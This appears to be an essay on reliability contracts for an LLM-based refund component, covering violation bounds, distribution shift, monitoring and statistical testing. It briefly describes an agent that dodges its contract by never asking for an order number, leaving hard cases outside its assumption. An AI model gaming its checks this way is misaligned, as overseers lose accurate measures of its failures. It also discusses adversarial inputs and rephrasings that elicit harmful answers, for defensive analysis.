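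Bhardwaj shows the value of recovery with a short calculation. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps has only a 37 percent chance of complying throughout. If it repairs 95 percent of its violations in time, the chance that it repairs all of them is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95 percent. The first figure counts only runs with no violations, while the second also counts runs in which every violation was repaired. The agent breaks its constraints just as often with recovery as without it. Recovery helps when the agent can apologize for a rude sentence, but not when the shop has already paid a refund, so R1 has to be a hard constraint.

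### R1 and R2 as complete contract lines

A violation probability is incomplete without the unit it applies to. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) defines the success probability as the share of single invocations that pass all their checks. Bhardwaj counts whole sessions. If the refund component calls its model five times to settle a complaint, a limit of 0.0001 per call allows a violation probability of up to 0.0005 per complaint.

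A limit per year is much stricter. Suppose the shop settles 120,000 refund requests a year. To have a 99 percent chance of a year without any overpayment, it would need a violation probability of about one in 12 million per request, if violations are independent. If the shop instead accepts an average of 12 overpayments a year, then ε = 0.0001 per request, even if violations are not independent.

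For R2, suppose the shop's clerks used to grant the wrong amount in about one case in 50, and the shop wants the component to do at least as well. The two contract lines could then look like this:

| | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The order record is present; T is correct and not negative; requests follow the distribution D | The same, and the component receives the current refund policy |
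| Guarantee | r ≤ T | r is the amount that the policy grants, judged from the message and record alone |
| Violation probability, given the assumption | ε = 0.0001 overall and 0.001 for voucher orders | ε = 0.02 |
| Unit counted | One refund request, from the first message to the amount that reaches the payment component, with all retries | The same |
| Sources of randomness | Choice of request from D, token sampling with a new seed for each call, numerical variation under normal load, retrieved passages, tool results | The same, and the choice of clerks who judge the refund |
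| Fixed conditions | Model version, instructions, sampling settings, retry rule | The same, and the procedure for judging refunds |

The R1 line means that when a customer asks for a refund and the order record is correct, the chance that the payment component receives an amount above the order total is at most one in 10,000. Voucher orders have their own limit because the overall average could hide a much higher failure rate among them.

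The R2 line includes the choice of clerks because one pair may accept a refund that another pair would count as a violation. A supervisor could settle disagreements within a pair. The clerks work from the message and record alone, so that a customer's false claim does not count as the component's mistake.

The numbers apply only under the fixed conditions. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly limit their reliability certificates to a given distribution of tasks, set of model versions and way of connecting the agents.

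It also helps to note beside each requirement how the shop enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance. A prompt-only constraint appears in the model's instructions, but no code checks it. With a code-checked constraint, a program rejects or repairs values that break it. With a capability-bound constraint, the component cannot break it, for example because it has no access to the necessary tool. If the shop only instructs its model never to refund more than the order total, R1 is prompt-only, and ε measures how often that instruction fails. The shop can add a code check for R1 but not for R2.

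The violation probability ε limits how often the component may violate the guarantee. The confidence level 1 − α describes the procedure used to estimate the component's actual violation rate, so it belongs in the test report and appears in neither line.

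## Writing the assumption as a distribution and checking it in use

The R1 line limits overpayments on requests that follow the input distribution D, so the shop has to specify D, not just a set of allowed inputs. Suppose a component overpays on one voucher order in five and never on other orders. In a month when 0.5 percent of refund requests concern voucher orders, it overpays on 0.1 percent of requests. If the shop then sends vouchers to all its customers and half of the requests concern voucher orders, the same component overpays on 10 percent. Every request in both months satisfies the assumption that the order record is present and T is correct.

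Software reliability engineers call D the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* as the probability distribution of inputs in actual operation. Two users with different operational profiles can therefore see different failure rates from the same program, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

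For the same reason, a test set of difficult cases is good for finding faults but does not measure the violation rate in use. If the shop fills its tests with voucher disputes, it measures the rate for a month in which most requests are voucher disputes, and such a month may never occur.

### Describing D

A description of D starts with the operating conditions under which the contract applies. For robots and AI agents, Bensalem and colleagues list five kinds: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as time of day and access restrictions), the rules on authorisation, and social norms. For a refund service, they are more likely to be sales channels, languages, product types and the version of the refund policy.

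The next part of the assumption is the proportion of each case type within those conditions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) suggests dividing the possible requests into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group's share from a usage log. A short log leaves the shares uncertain, so the method gives a range. If m of M logged requests belong to a group, its estimated share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior beliefs. With s = 2, one voucher order in a log of 50 requests gives a range of 1.9 to 5.8 percent, and 20 voucher orders in a log of 1,000 give 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

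The shop's description could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Refund requests in English, by web form or email, for physical goods, under policy version 7 |
| Dates | Requests received from 1 September to 30 November 2026 |
| Sampling procedure | A random sample of 5,000 complete requests from the log, including those that staff took over or customers abandoned |
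| Case types | 2 percent voucher orders, 98 percent other orders |
| Valid until | 28 February 2027, or earlier if voucher orders exceed the stated share |

The sampling procedure matters because a log can leave out difficult cases. If staff handle the angriest customers by phone and nobody records those requests, D describes only the easier requests.

### Two bounds for a changed distribution

Suppose the shop has shown that the violation rate under D is at most ε, but requests now follow a different distribution D′. Let q(x) be the component's chance of violating the guarantee on input x. The old rate is the sum of D(x)q(x) over all inputs, and the new rate is the sum of D′(x)q(x).

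One way to compare D and D′ is their total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. It equals the sum of D′(x) − D(x) over the inputs that have become more common. Since q(x) lies between 0 and 1,

new rate − old rate = Σ [D′(x) − D(x)] q(x) ≤ d,

and the new rate is at most ε + d. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a general form of this inequality. With ε = 0.001 and d = 0.02, the bound is 0.021.

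The other way is to find the largest density ratio c, the greatest factor by which any input has become more common. If D′(x) ≤ c D(x) for every x, then

new rate = Σ D′(x) q(x) ≤ c Σ D(x) q(x) ≤ cε.

With ε = 0.001 and c = 5, the bound is 0.005. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes how statisticians use limits of this kind to state how far a new population may differ from the one they sampled.

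Suppose a sale raises voucher orders from 0.5 to 2.5 percent of requests, while the mix of messages within each group stays the same. Then d = 0.02 and c = 5. The component from the opening example overpays on a fifth of voucher orders, so its new overpayment rate is 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005, which equals the ratio bound.

Only the distance bound is useful when a new kind of request arrives. If 2 percent of requests concern digital gift cards, which never occurred under D, c is infinite but the distance is 0.02. If the component fails on every gift card request, the failure rate rises to nearly 0.021.

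Both bounds are worst cases, but a shift can also lower the violation rate. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) adjusts a failure bound from simulated tests to account for the difference between simulation and reality. The adjusted guarantee remains valid but is pessimistic when the real robot is more reliable than the simulated one.

The derivations also assume that q(x) stays the same. For R1 this is reasonable while the component is unchanged, because r ≤ T means the same thing every month. But R2 depends on the shop's refund policy. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and the component still applies the old policy, its violation rate can jump even though customers send the same messages.

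### Why the distance and the ratio are hard to know

Nearly every customer message is unique. If the shop compares the messages from two months word for word, they hardly overlap, so the measured distance is close to 1 even if the underlying distribution has not changed. The ratio is also hard to estimate, because a kind of message missing from the old sample might be new or just rare. Camera images have the same problem.

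More data does not solve the problem. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) considers inputs described by n yes-or-no features. Testing whether all combinations are equally likely, as measured by total variation distance, requires a number of samples that grows like 2 to the power n/2. For 100 features, that is around 10¹⁵ messages. If the features are continuous, no finite number is enough.

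Bun and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem, which needs far fewer samples. They fix a limited class of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the message quote a price?", and check whether the frequency of yes answers has changed for any of them. With 50 such questions, about 9,500 recent messages are enough to measure every frequency to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence for all 50 together. But the result limits the change in the violation rate only if the questions capture what makes the component fail. If the component overpays when customers mention a wedding and none of the questions is about weddings, all 50 comparisons can show no change while the violation rate multiplies.

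The damage from a shift varies widely. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes models that answer only when their stated confidence exceeds a threshold. When thresholds set for an error rate of at most 20 percent on one set of questions, ARC, were used on another, TruthfulQA, the error rate exceeded that limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points, depending on the model. In *CARE* (2026), which covers medical summaries, 19 of 20 thresholds moved between datasets stayed within a 15 percent limit, and the other reached 15.5 percent. Their rates had been well below the limit on the original data, and this margin absorbed much of the shift. A shop that expects its mix of requests to change should therefore aim for a tested rate well below ε.

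### Measuring each situation separately

The bounds are loose partly because they allow for the case where all violations fall on the inputs that have become more common. If the shop knows the violation rate for each group, it can calculate the new average rate directly.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) builds this into an assume-guarantee contract. It divides operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy, night". The assumption records how often each situation occurs, and the guarantee has a separate success rate for each. The paper tests the method on a program that detects people in street photographs. The table shows the program's recall, the share of people it found.

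| Situation | People | Found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, so the last row is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 0.25. The uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases. The correction matters most for tiny samples. For example, only one truck appeared on a foggy night, and the program missed it. Herd and colleagues report a recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, where a plain average would give a recall of zero.

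A sample of 22 people is small but enough to show a problem. If the true recall in fog at dawn or dusk were 0.65, the chance of detecting five or fewer of them would be below one in 10,000, assuming independent cases, which is not quite true of people in the same photograph. The pooled figure hides this weakness and also understates the uncertainty. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate rates, weighted by how often each situation occurs, they got the same average recall with 15 to 25 times as much uncertainty, depending on the type of object.

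The shop can use separate rates to find out when its contract stops holding. Suppose an improved refund component has a violation probability of 0.001 on voucher orders, the limit in the R1 line, and 0.00008 on other orders. If v is the share of voucher orders, the overall probability is

(1 − v) × 0.00008 + v × 0.001 = 0.00008 + 0.00092v.

This stays below the overall limit of 0.0001 only while v is at most about 2.2 percent. The shop can enter that figure in the last row of its description of D and check it every day by counting voucher orders.

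The method depends on having enough data for each situation and assigning cases to the right one. Ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations, most of them with little data. Mislabelled cases distort the rates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into the fog group, the estimated recall in fog rose. The method also gives old and new evidence equal weight, so its estimates change slowly when performance within a situation changes. It gives no information about conditions that nobody thought to list.

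### Drift scores and statistical tests

A drift score measures how far a component's recent behaviour has moved from its behaviour in a reference period. Bhardwaj defines one for AI agents as a weighted average of the weighted share of constraints the agent is currently breaking and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its recent actions and those in the reference period. The divergence is 0 if the proportions of actions are identical in both periods and 1 if the periods have no actions in common. It can rise before the agent breaks any constraint, so Bhardwaj treats it as an early warning.

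The number is hard to interpret, however. If a component used to grant half of all requests and now grants 70 percent, the divergence is only about 0.03. Bhardwaj leaves the alarm thresholds to each deployment. A drift score also does not bound the violation probability, and it can rise because the customers, the model, or both have changed.

A statistical test can watch the violation rate itself. The test in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) raises an alarm when

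lower bound on the current rate > upper bound on the tested rate + tolerance.

It isn't triggered by harmless shifts, and its bounds hold simultaneously at all times, so the shop can check every day without accumulating false alarms. But it requires judging the current cases. Code can do this for R1 on every request, while R2 needs clerks, who can judge only a sample.

Rare violations make any such test slow. At 10,000 requests a month and a rate of 0.0001, the shop expects one overpayment a month, and it would take many months to tell a real increase to two a month from bad luck. By contrast, a rise in voucher orders from 2 to 4 percent raises the monthly count from about 200 to about 400, which is obvious at once. The shop should therefore watch both the inputs and the violations.

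Monitoring inputs does not catch a change in the correct answers if the messages stay the same, as with the shortened refund period. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measures both kinds of change for systems that answer only some requests. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30 percent, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 0.753. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored that share to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests. Reweighting could not help when only the correct answers changed. Monitoring detected a 2.5 percent change of this kind only 11.3 percent of the time after 2,000 checks.

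### What theory says about testing the assumption

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, pair a learning algorithm with a tester that uses data to check the learner's assumption about the distribution. The tester must be likely to accept if the assumption is true, and it must be unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner produces a bad result. The tester may therefore accept a distribution that breaks the assumption if the learner still works on it.

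How much time testing adds depends on what the learner has to learn. For halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, testing adds little to the learning time. For convex sets, a richer class, the best known learning algorithm takes time that grows roughly like 2^√n for n features, but any tester and learner together need time that grows like 2^n. So no general method can add a fast test to every learning algorithm.

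*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) extends the idea to data that changes between training and use. Its algorithm receives old cases with correct answers and new cases without them. It either rejects or accepts and outputs a rule with a guaranteed error rate on the new cases. One version compares the averages of the features and of their products, and rejects if these differ too much between old and new cases. In the shop example, these averages would be how often customers use a voucher, how often they quote a price, and how often they do both. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some neural networks.

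The new cases cannot reveal everything, because nobody has labelled them. A standard result, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, takes as a starting point, bounds the error of any yes-or-no predictor:

new error ≤ old error + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy measures how much more the predictor disagrees with some rule from a chosen class on new cases than on old ones, and engineers can estimate it without labels. The term λ is the smallest combined error on old and new cases that any single rule in the class achieves. Estimating λ generally requires labels from the new distribution. Stavropoulos shows how to train a predictor that nearly removes the old error from the bound, but λ remains. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

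For refunds, λ would probably be large, because no simple rule decides complaints well, and a large λ makes the bound useless. The guarantees also depend on regularities in the training data, such as features that follow a bell curve, and customer messages have no comparable regularity. The shop can still use an accept-or-reject test. Each week it can compare the new requests with its description of D and have clerks judge a small sample. If either check fails, the shop stops relying on ε and sends the affected requests to staff.

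### When outputs change later inputs

A component's own decisions can change D. Suppose customers discover that quoting the list price on a voucher order sometimes brings a larger refund, and tell others. If the share of such messages doubles each month from 0.5 percent and the component overpays on a fifth of them, the overall violation rate rises from 0.1 to 0.8 percent in three months. A test on pre-launch requests cannot show this, because the component had not yet influenced those requests.

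*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) deals with a similar loop in electricity grids. A fast approximate model decides which possible line failures need no full calculation, and the controller's actions then change the state of the grid, so thresholds set on historical data stop controlling the error rate. Reweighting that data would require the density ratio between past and present, which the loop makes unknown. The paper instead proposes auditing a fresh random sample from current operation, which would suit the shop too.

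A loop can also make a contract easier to satisfy than it should be. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player is injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. Similarly, if the shop's contract assumes that the customer has supplied an order number, an agent that never asks for one leaves many difficult requests outside the assumption, so they are not counted in the conditional violation probability.

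Bloem and colleagues discuss one safeguard, which is to require that the surroundings can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. A rule that customers must enter the order number in a form before the agent starts would meet this requirement. The shop should also watch P(A), the share of requests that satisfy the assumption, because a fall may mean that the component itself is causing requests to violate the assumption.

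### Attackers

An attacker looks for inputs that cause violations, so the average violation rate over ordinary customers does not limit the rate an attacker can achieve. If every request comes from an attacker who has found a message that always causes a violation, the violation rate is 1, even if that message has a probability of one in a billion under D. The distance bound and the ratio bound both exceed 1 in this case, so neither limits the violation rate.

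The average is still useful if attackers send only a small share of the requests. If that share is at most s and the other requests follow D, the overall rate is at most (1 − s)ε + s, which is about 0.002 when ε = 0.001 and one request in 1,000 is hostile. The shop has to enforce the limit on s, for instance by allowing one refund request per order, but an attacker with many accounts may get around it.

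Adding known attacks to the test sample is of limited help, because attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that the distribution behind a certificate may include adversarial prompts, but that any change to the distribution requires a new calculation. For such reasons, Zhao separates claims about reliability from claims about security, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that security analysis normally starts from an explicit description of the attacker.

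The shop has three options for hostile inputs, which it can combine:

- **A per-input bound.** This holds for whatever message the attacker picks, although the attacker can try again, so the shop also has to limit the number of attempts. With a bound of 0.001, three independent attempts succeed at least once with a probability of up to 0.3 percent. Tests cannot establish such a bound for free text.
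- **A check outside the model.** Code that compares r with T before every payment works in the same way for honest and hostile messages, so R1 no longer depends on D. No such check exists for R2.
- **An open exclusion.** The contract can state that ε does not cover messages written to cause a wrong refund, and the shop can report the results of attack tests separately.

An openly stated exclusion is honest but hard to apply, because the shop can rarely tell a customer's intentions from a message. For example, a customer who quotes the list price may be confused or dishonest. The shop should therefore record every violation, whatever motive it suspects, and use the exclusion only to tell readers what the tests did not measure.

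### Guarantees that weaken in proportion

Under a classical contract, a component's guarantee no longer applies once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving every plane without breaking its contract. Most people would prefer that it respond a little more slowly.

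An earlier tool, described in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012), builds controllers for which a finite number of broken assumptions leads to only a finite number of broken guarantees. For physical systems, engineers can measure the size of a breach as well as count breaches. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) bases each subsystem's contract on the largest disturbance the subsystem can tolerate while still meeting its requirements.

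The robust contracts that Bensalem and colleagues propose for AI agents also depend on such a measure. Under such a contract, a run at distance e from satisfying the assumption is at most Ke from satisfying the guarantee, for some fixed K. If the recorded order total is a cent too high, a component that keeps r within that total overpays by at most a cent, so K = 1. Bensalem and colleagues want the approach to cover changes in an agent's surroundings and new kinds of plans that the model produces, but they still expect engineers to detect large changes and recertify the system.

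For language, nobody has a suitable distance e. Changing one letter can reverse a message's meaning, as with "not received" and "now received", and two messages with no words in common can make the same request. Bensalem and colleagues say that existing robustness methods handle small changes to tokens but do not capture whether two plans mean the same thing. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) reports that even for formal specifications, researchers still have no meaningful numerical measure for comparing temporal-logic formulas when neither implies the other.

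The shop can avoid the problem by measuring the distance between mixes of requests instead of between messages. Under the formula 0.00008 + 0.00092v, the guarantee weakens gradually as the share of voucher orders, v, rises. If voucher orders rise from 2 to 10 percent of requests, the violation probability rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.00017, provided that the violation rates within the two groups stay the same. The contract could state this formula alongside the fixed limit so that staff know what to expect during a sale.

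## Estimating the violation probability from tests

Suppose the shop runs its refund component on 1,000 requests drawn at random from D and finds no refund above the order total. The measured violation rate is zero, but a component that overpays on one request in 1,000 would also show no violations in 37 percent of such tests. The shop therefore cannot use the measured rate in its contract. It needs an upper bound ε on the true rate and a confidence level 1 − α for the procedure that produced the bound.

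### The exact binomial bound

If the n test cases are independent draws from D, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn a count of k violations into a bound. The upper bound u is the violation rate at which a result this good would have had a probability of only α:

P[k or fewer violations in n cases, if the true rate is u] = α.

With no violations this becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = α, so u = 1 − α^(1/n). At 95 percent confidence, u is close to 3/n, and 2,995 tests without a violation support an ε of 0.001. Three violations in 3,000 tests give a measured rate of 0.001 but an upper bound of about 0.0026.

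If many shops tested their components this way, at least 95 percent of them would get a bound that holds. This does not mean that a particular component has a 95 percent chance of being within its limit.

The choice of α also does not limit the chance that a good component fails the test. A component with a true rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of passing a test of 3,000 cases with no violations allowed. If the shop plans 7,750 cases and allows up to three violations, which supports the same ε, the chance rises to 46 percent. A component with a true rate of 0.0001 passes the shorter test 74 percent of the time.

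For the earlier contract lines, the overall limit of 0.0001 on R1 needs about 30,000 clean requests. The limit of 0.001 for voucher orders needs 3,000 clean voucher orders, which the shop should sample separately because only one request in 50 concerns a voucher. The limit of 0.02 on R2 needs 149 clean cases, or about 850 cases if ten of them are violations. If the shop wants 95 percent confidence that all three bounds hold together, it can divide α by three, which increases the voucher test to about 4,100 clean cases.

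### Hoeffding's bound and sequential tests

A simpler formula comes from an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963. With confidence 1 − α,

true rate ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

For 3,000 clean tests, this formula gives a bound of 0.022, more than 20 times the exact bound, because it allows for as much random variation as a violation rate of one half would produce. Unlike the binomial formula, it also works for graded scores between 0 and 1, such as politeness ratings.

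A sequential test does not fix the number of cases in advance. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald published in 1945, the tester picks a reliability p₀ that is too low and a higher one, p₁, that is good enough. With p₀ = 0.85 and p₁ = 0.95, each successful session multiplies a running score by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each failed one multiplies it by 0.05/0.15, or one third. The score starts at 1, and the component passes when the score reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05 this threshold is 20, which the component reaches after 27 successes with no failures.

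Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that this test needs about 58 sessions on average, whereas measuring the reliability to within 0.1 using Hoeffding's inequality takes 184. For an accuracy of 0.01, they calculate about 300 sessions for the test and 18,445 using Hoeffding's inequality.

Much of that saving comes from comparing the sequential test with Hoeffding's inequality. A fixed test of 100 sessions that allows at most eight failures would wrongly pass a component with reliability 0.85 about 3 percent of the time, and would correctly pass one with reliability 0.95 about 94 percent of the time. So the fair comparison is closer to 58 sessions against 100. The figure of 300 matches the paper's formula for a component that never fails, tested against a reliability of 0.99. The exact binomial bound needs 299 sessions without a failure for such a component, so the sequential test saves nothing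 in that case.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the shop plans 3,000 tests and finds one violation. The bound is 0.0016, so the shop keeps testing until the bound falls to 0.001. That takes about 4,750 tests in total if no more violations occur, or 6,300 if one more does. Each bound would be valid if the shop had chosen that number of tests beforehand. But extending the tests after seeing the results gives a component whose true rate is exactly 0.001 several chances to pass by luck.

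| Violations so far | Tests at which the bound reaches 0.001 | Chance that the component has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 9,150 | 11.9% |

If the shop never stops testing, this component eventually passes. The same thing happens when a team watches a dashboard and launches on the first day the numbers look good.

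Anytime-valid methods allow the shop to look after every case and stop whenever it likes. The version that Bhardwaj and colleagues use works like a series of bets against the claim that the component is too unreliable. The shop starts with a wealth of 1, and each case multiplies it by

1 + λ(y − p₀),

where y is 1 if the component kept its guarantee and 0 if it did not, p₀ is the reliability to beat, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the case. If the component's reliability never exceeds p₀, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole sequence of cases, so it does not matter when the shop stops.

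For a limit of 0.001, p₀ is 0.999. With λ = 0.9, a clean case multiplies the wealth by 1.0009 and a violation cuts it to about a tenth. The component passes after about 3,330 clean cases, and each violation adds about 2,550. With one violation, the test therefore takes nearly 5,900 cases, compared with 4,750 for a test of fixed size. It needs the extra cases because the tester is free to choose when to stop. A bet close to the maximum would pass a flawless component after 2,995 cases, but one violation would wipe out nearly all the wealth. The size of the bet affects only how long the test takes. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried six bet sizes in a simulation of 8,000 sequences with reliability exactly at the limit, and the share of false passes was at most 4.7 percent.

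A pass of this kind is permanent. In one check, a component passed and then failed 340 times in a row, and its certificate remained valid. This is correct because the test rejects only the claim that the reliability was at or below p₀ throughout. Anyone who wants to know whether the component is still reliable also has to monitor its current violation rate.

### Conformal prediction

R2 can also include a margin around the component's answer. Conformal prediction calculates that margin from past errors. Suppose clerks have determined the right refund for 99 requests. The shop calculates how far the component's amount was from the right one in each case and takes the 95th smallest error, say 12 euros. On the next request, the right refund lies within 12 euros of the component's amount with a probability of at least 95 percent.

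The proof ranks the new request's error together with the 99 old ones. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the 95 smallest with a probability of at least 95 percent. For n past cases and a miss rate of ε, the shop takes the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The proof requires no assumption about how the component works or how its errors are distributed.

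The 95 percent is an average over requests, so the margin could miss on every voucher order if voucher orders make up 2 percent of requests. It is also an average over the possible sets of 99 past cases. For one such set in 20, the true miss rate is about 9 percent or more. A shop that wants a bound with a confidence level, as in the binomial test, has to use more cases or take a higher rank.

Suppose the shop uses a version of the method that lists the possible refunds, pays automatically when the list has one entry, and sends the other requests to staff. The 5 percent miss rate still applies to all requests together. If half of the requests produce a list with one entry and all the misses fall in that half, 10 percent of the automatic payments are wrong.

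Independent draws from the same distribution are always exchangeable. Requests from before and during a sale usually are not, and neither are errors from before and after a model update. If clerks keep judging a sample, the shop would notice the right amount falling outside the margin too often.

### Dependent cases and repeated inputs

The binomial bound assumes independent cases, but steps within an agent session are not independent, because one misread instruction at the start can cause errors in all the later steps. If the shop tests 100 sessions of 30 steps each and none of them breaks R1, the result supports a bound of about 3 percent per session. It does not support the bound of 0.001 per step that the shop would get by treating all 3,000 steps as independent.

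Sessions can also depend on each other, for instance when they share a busy server. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for this by correlating failures in successive tasks. In the worst of 19 cases, dependence raised the variance of the estimate by 15 percent, so 3,000 tasks gave as much information as about 2,600 independent ones. A shop can check by comparing days. If violations cluster on a few days much more than chance would explain, the bound is too optimistic.

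Some dependence can't be detected from the data. In an extreme example from the same paper, one coin toss decides the outcome of every task, so each task has a 50 percent chance of success but all of them succeed or fail together. Even the betting test, with p₀ set to 0.5, wrongly passes this component within eight tasks half of the time, because the test requires the chance of success to stay at or below p₀ given all earlier outcomes. A similar error would occur if a provider happened to run a better configuration during the week of the test. The shop can reduce this risk by spreading its tests over several weeks, but Bensalem and colleagues still list deriving bounds from dependent runs as an open problem for contracts on AI agents.

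Repeating a small set of inputs causes a related error. Suppose the shop runs 300 messages ten times each and finds no violations. If certain wordings always cause an overpayment and others never do, the nine repeats of each message add no information. The bound on the share of bad wordings is then 1 percent, not the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent messages would give. For a fixed number of runs, using a new message each time gives the most precise estimate of the average over D.

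The wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used another model to rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. It estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one original request about once in 8 million tries, but 28 percent of the time for the most harmful rephrasing. A million runs on the original wording would probably have produced no harmful answers.

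The bound also holds only for the distribution that the test cases came from. A violation rate well above the bound in the first weeks of service indicates that the inputs in service follow a different distribution.

### A grader that makes mistakes

R2 needs a person or another model as judge, and the judge's errors go straight into the estimate. If a grader catches a share s of the real violations and wrongly flags a share f of the good runs, a true violation rate p appears as

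flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a language model grades 3,000 of the shop's refunds and clerks review every refund it flags. The grader flags 60, and the clerks confirm 24 as violations. The review removes the false alarms but does not find the violations that the grader missed. For 24 violations in 3,000 cases, the binomial bound is about 1.1 percent, below the limit of 2 percent. If the grader catches 80 percent of violations, the shop has to divide this bound by 0.8, which gives 1.4 percent. If it catches only half, the bound is about 2.25 percent and the test no longer supports the contract.

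So the shop has to measure s. It could mix 50 refunds that clerks know are wrong in with the others. If the grader catches 40, the estimate of s is 80 percent, but the 95 percent lower confidence bound is only about 68 percent. The corrected bound on the violation probability is then roughly 1.65 percent. Since each of the two bounds can fail 5 percent of the time, the combined confidence is 90 percent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A grader built on the same model as the component may accept the same mistakes that the component makes, so testing it on errors that a clerk invented would overestimate s.

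Clerks should therefore also judge a random sample of the refunds that the grader passed. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring all their tasks with code. Angell and colleagues could not do this because no program recognises every harmful answer. They list their judge's fallibility as a limitation.

### Testing again after an update

A test result holds only under the fixed conditions in the contract, so changing the model, an instruction or the retry rule requires a new estimate.

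This also applies to small repairs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that is fixed after a failure. The fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault can make the program. In their view, running the program for a long time without seeing a failure from the fix seems to be the only way to become confident that it is as reliable as before. The same caution applies to a shop that rewrites its instructions after one overpayment on a voucher order.

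The shop also needs fresh cases if it has been using the old ones to improve the component. Suppose it runs 3,000 requests, finds two violations, adjusts the instructions and repeats the run until all 3,000 are clean. The final result provides little evidence about other requests, because the shop chose instructions that worked on these.

For R1, repeating the test takes only computing time, as long as the shop has stored enough requests. For R2, reusing old requests can save the clerks some work. If they have already judged the old version's refunds on 1,000 requests, and the new version grants a different amount on 30 of them, they need to judge only those 30. The other 970 verdicts still apply because the request and the refund are the same.

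### The limits of testing

Testing becomes impractical long before ε gets as small as the values aircraft makers use. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or one failure per 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testing one copy would take an average of about 1.1 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

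Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. The ratio rose because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures.

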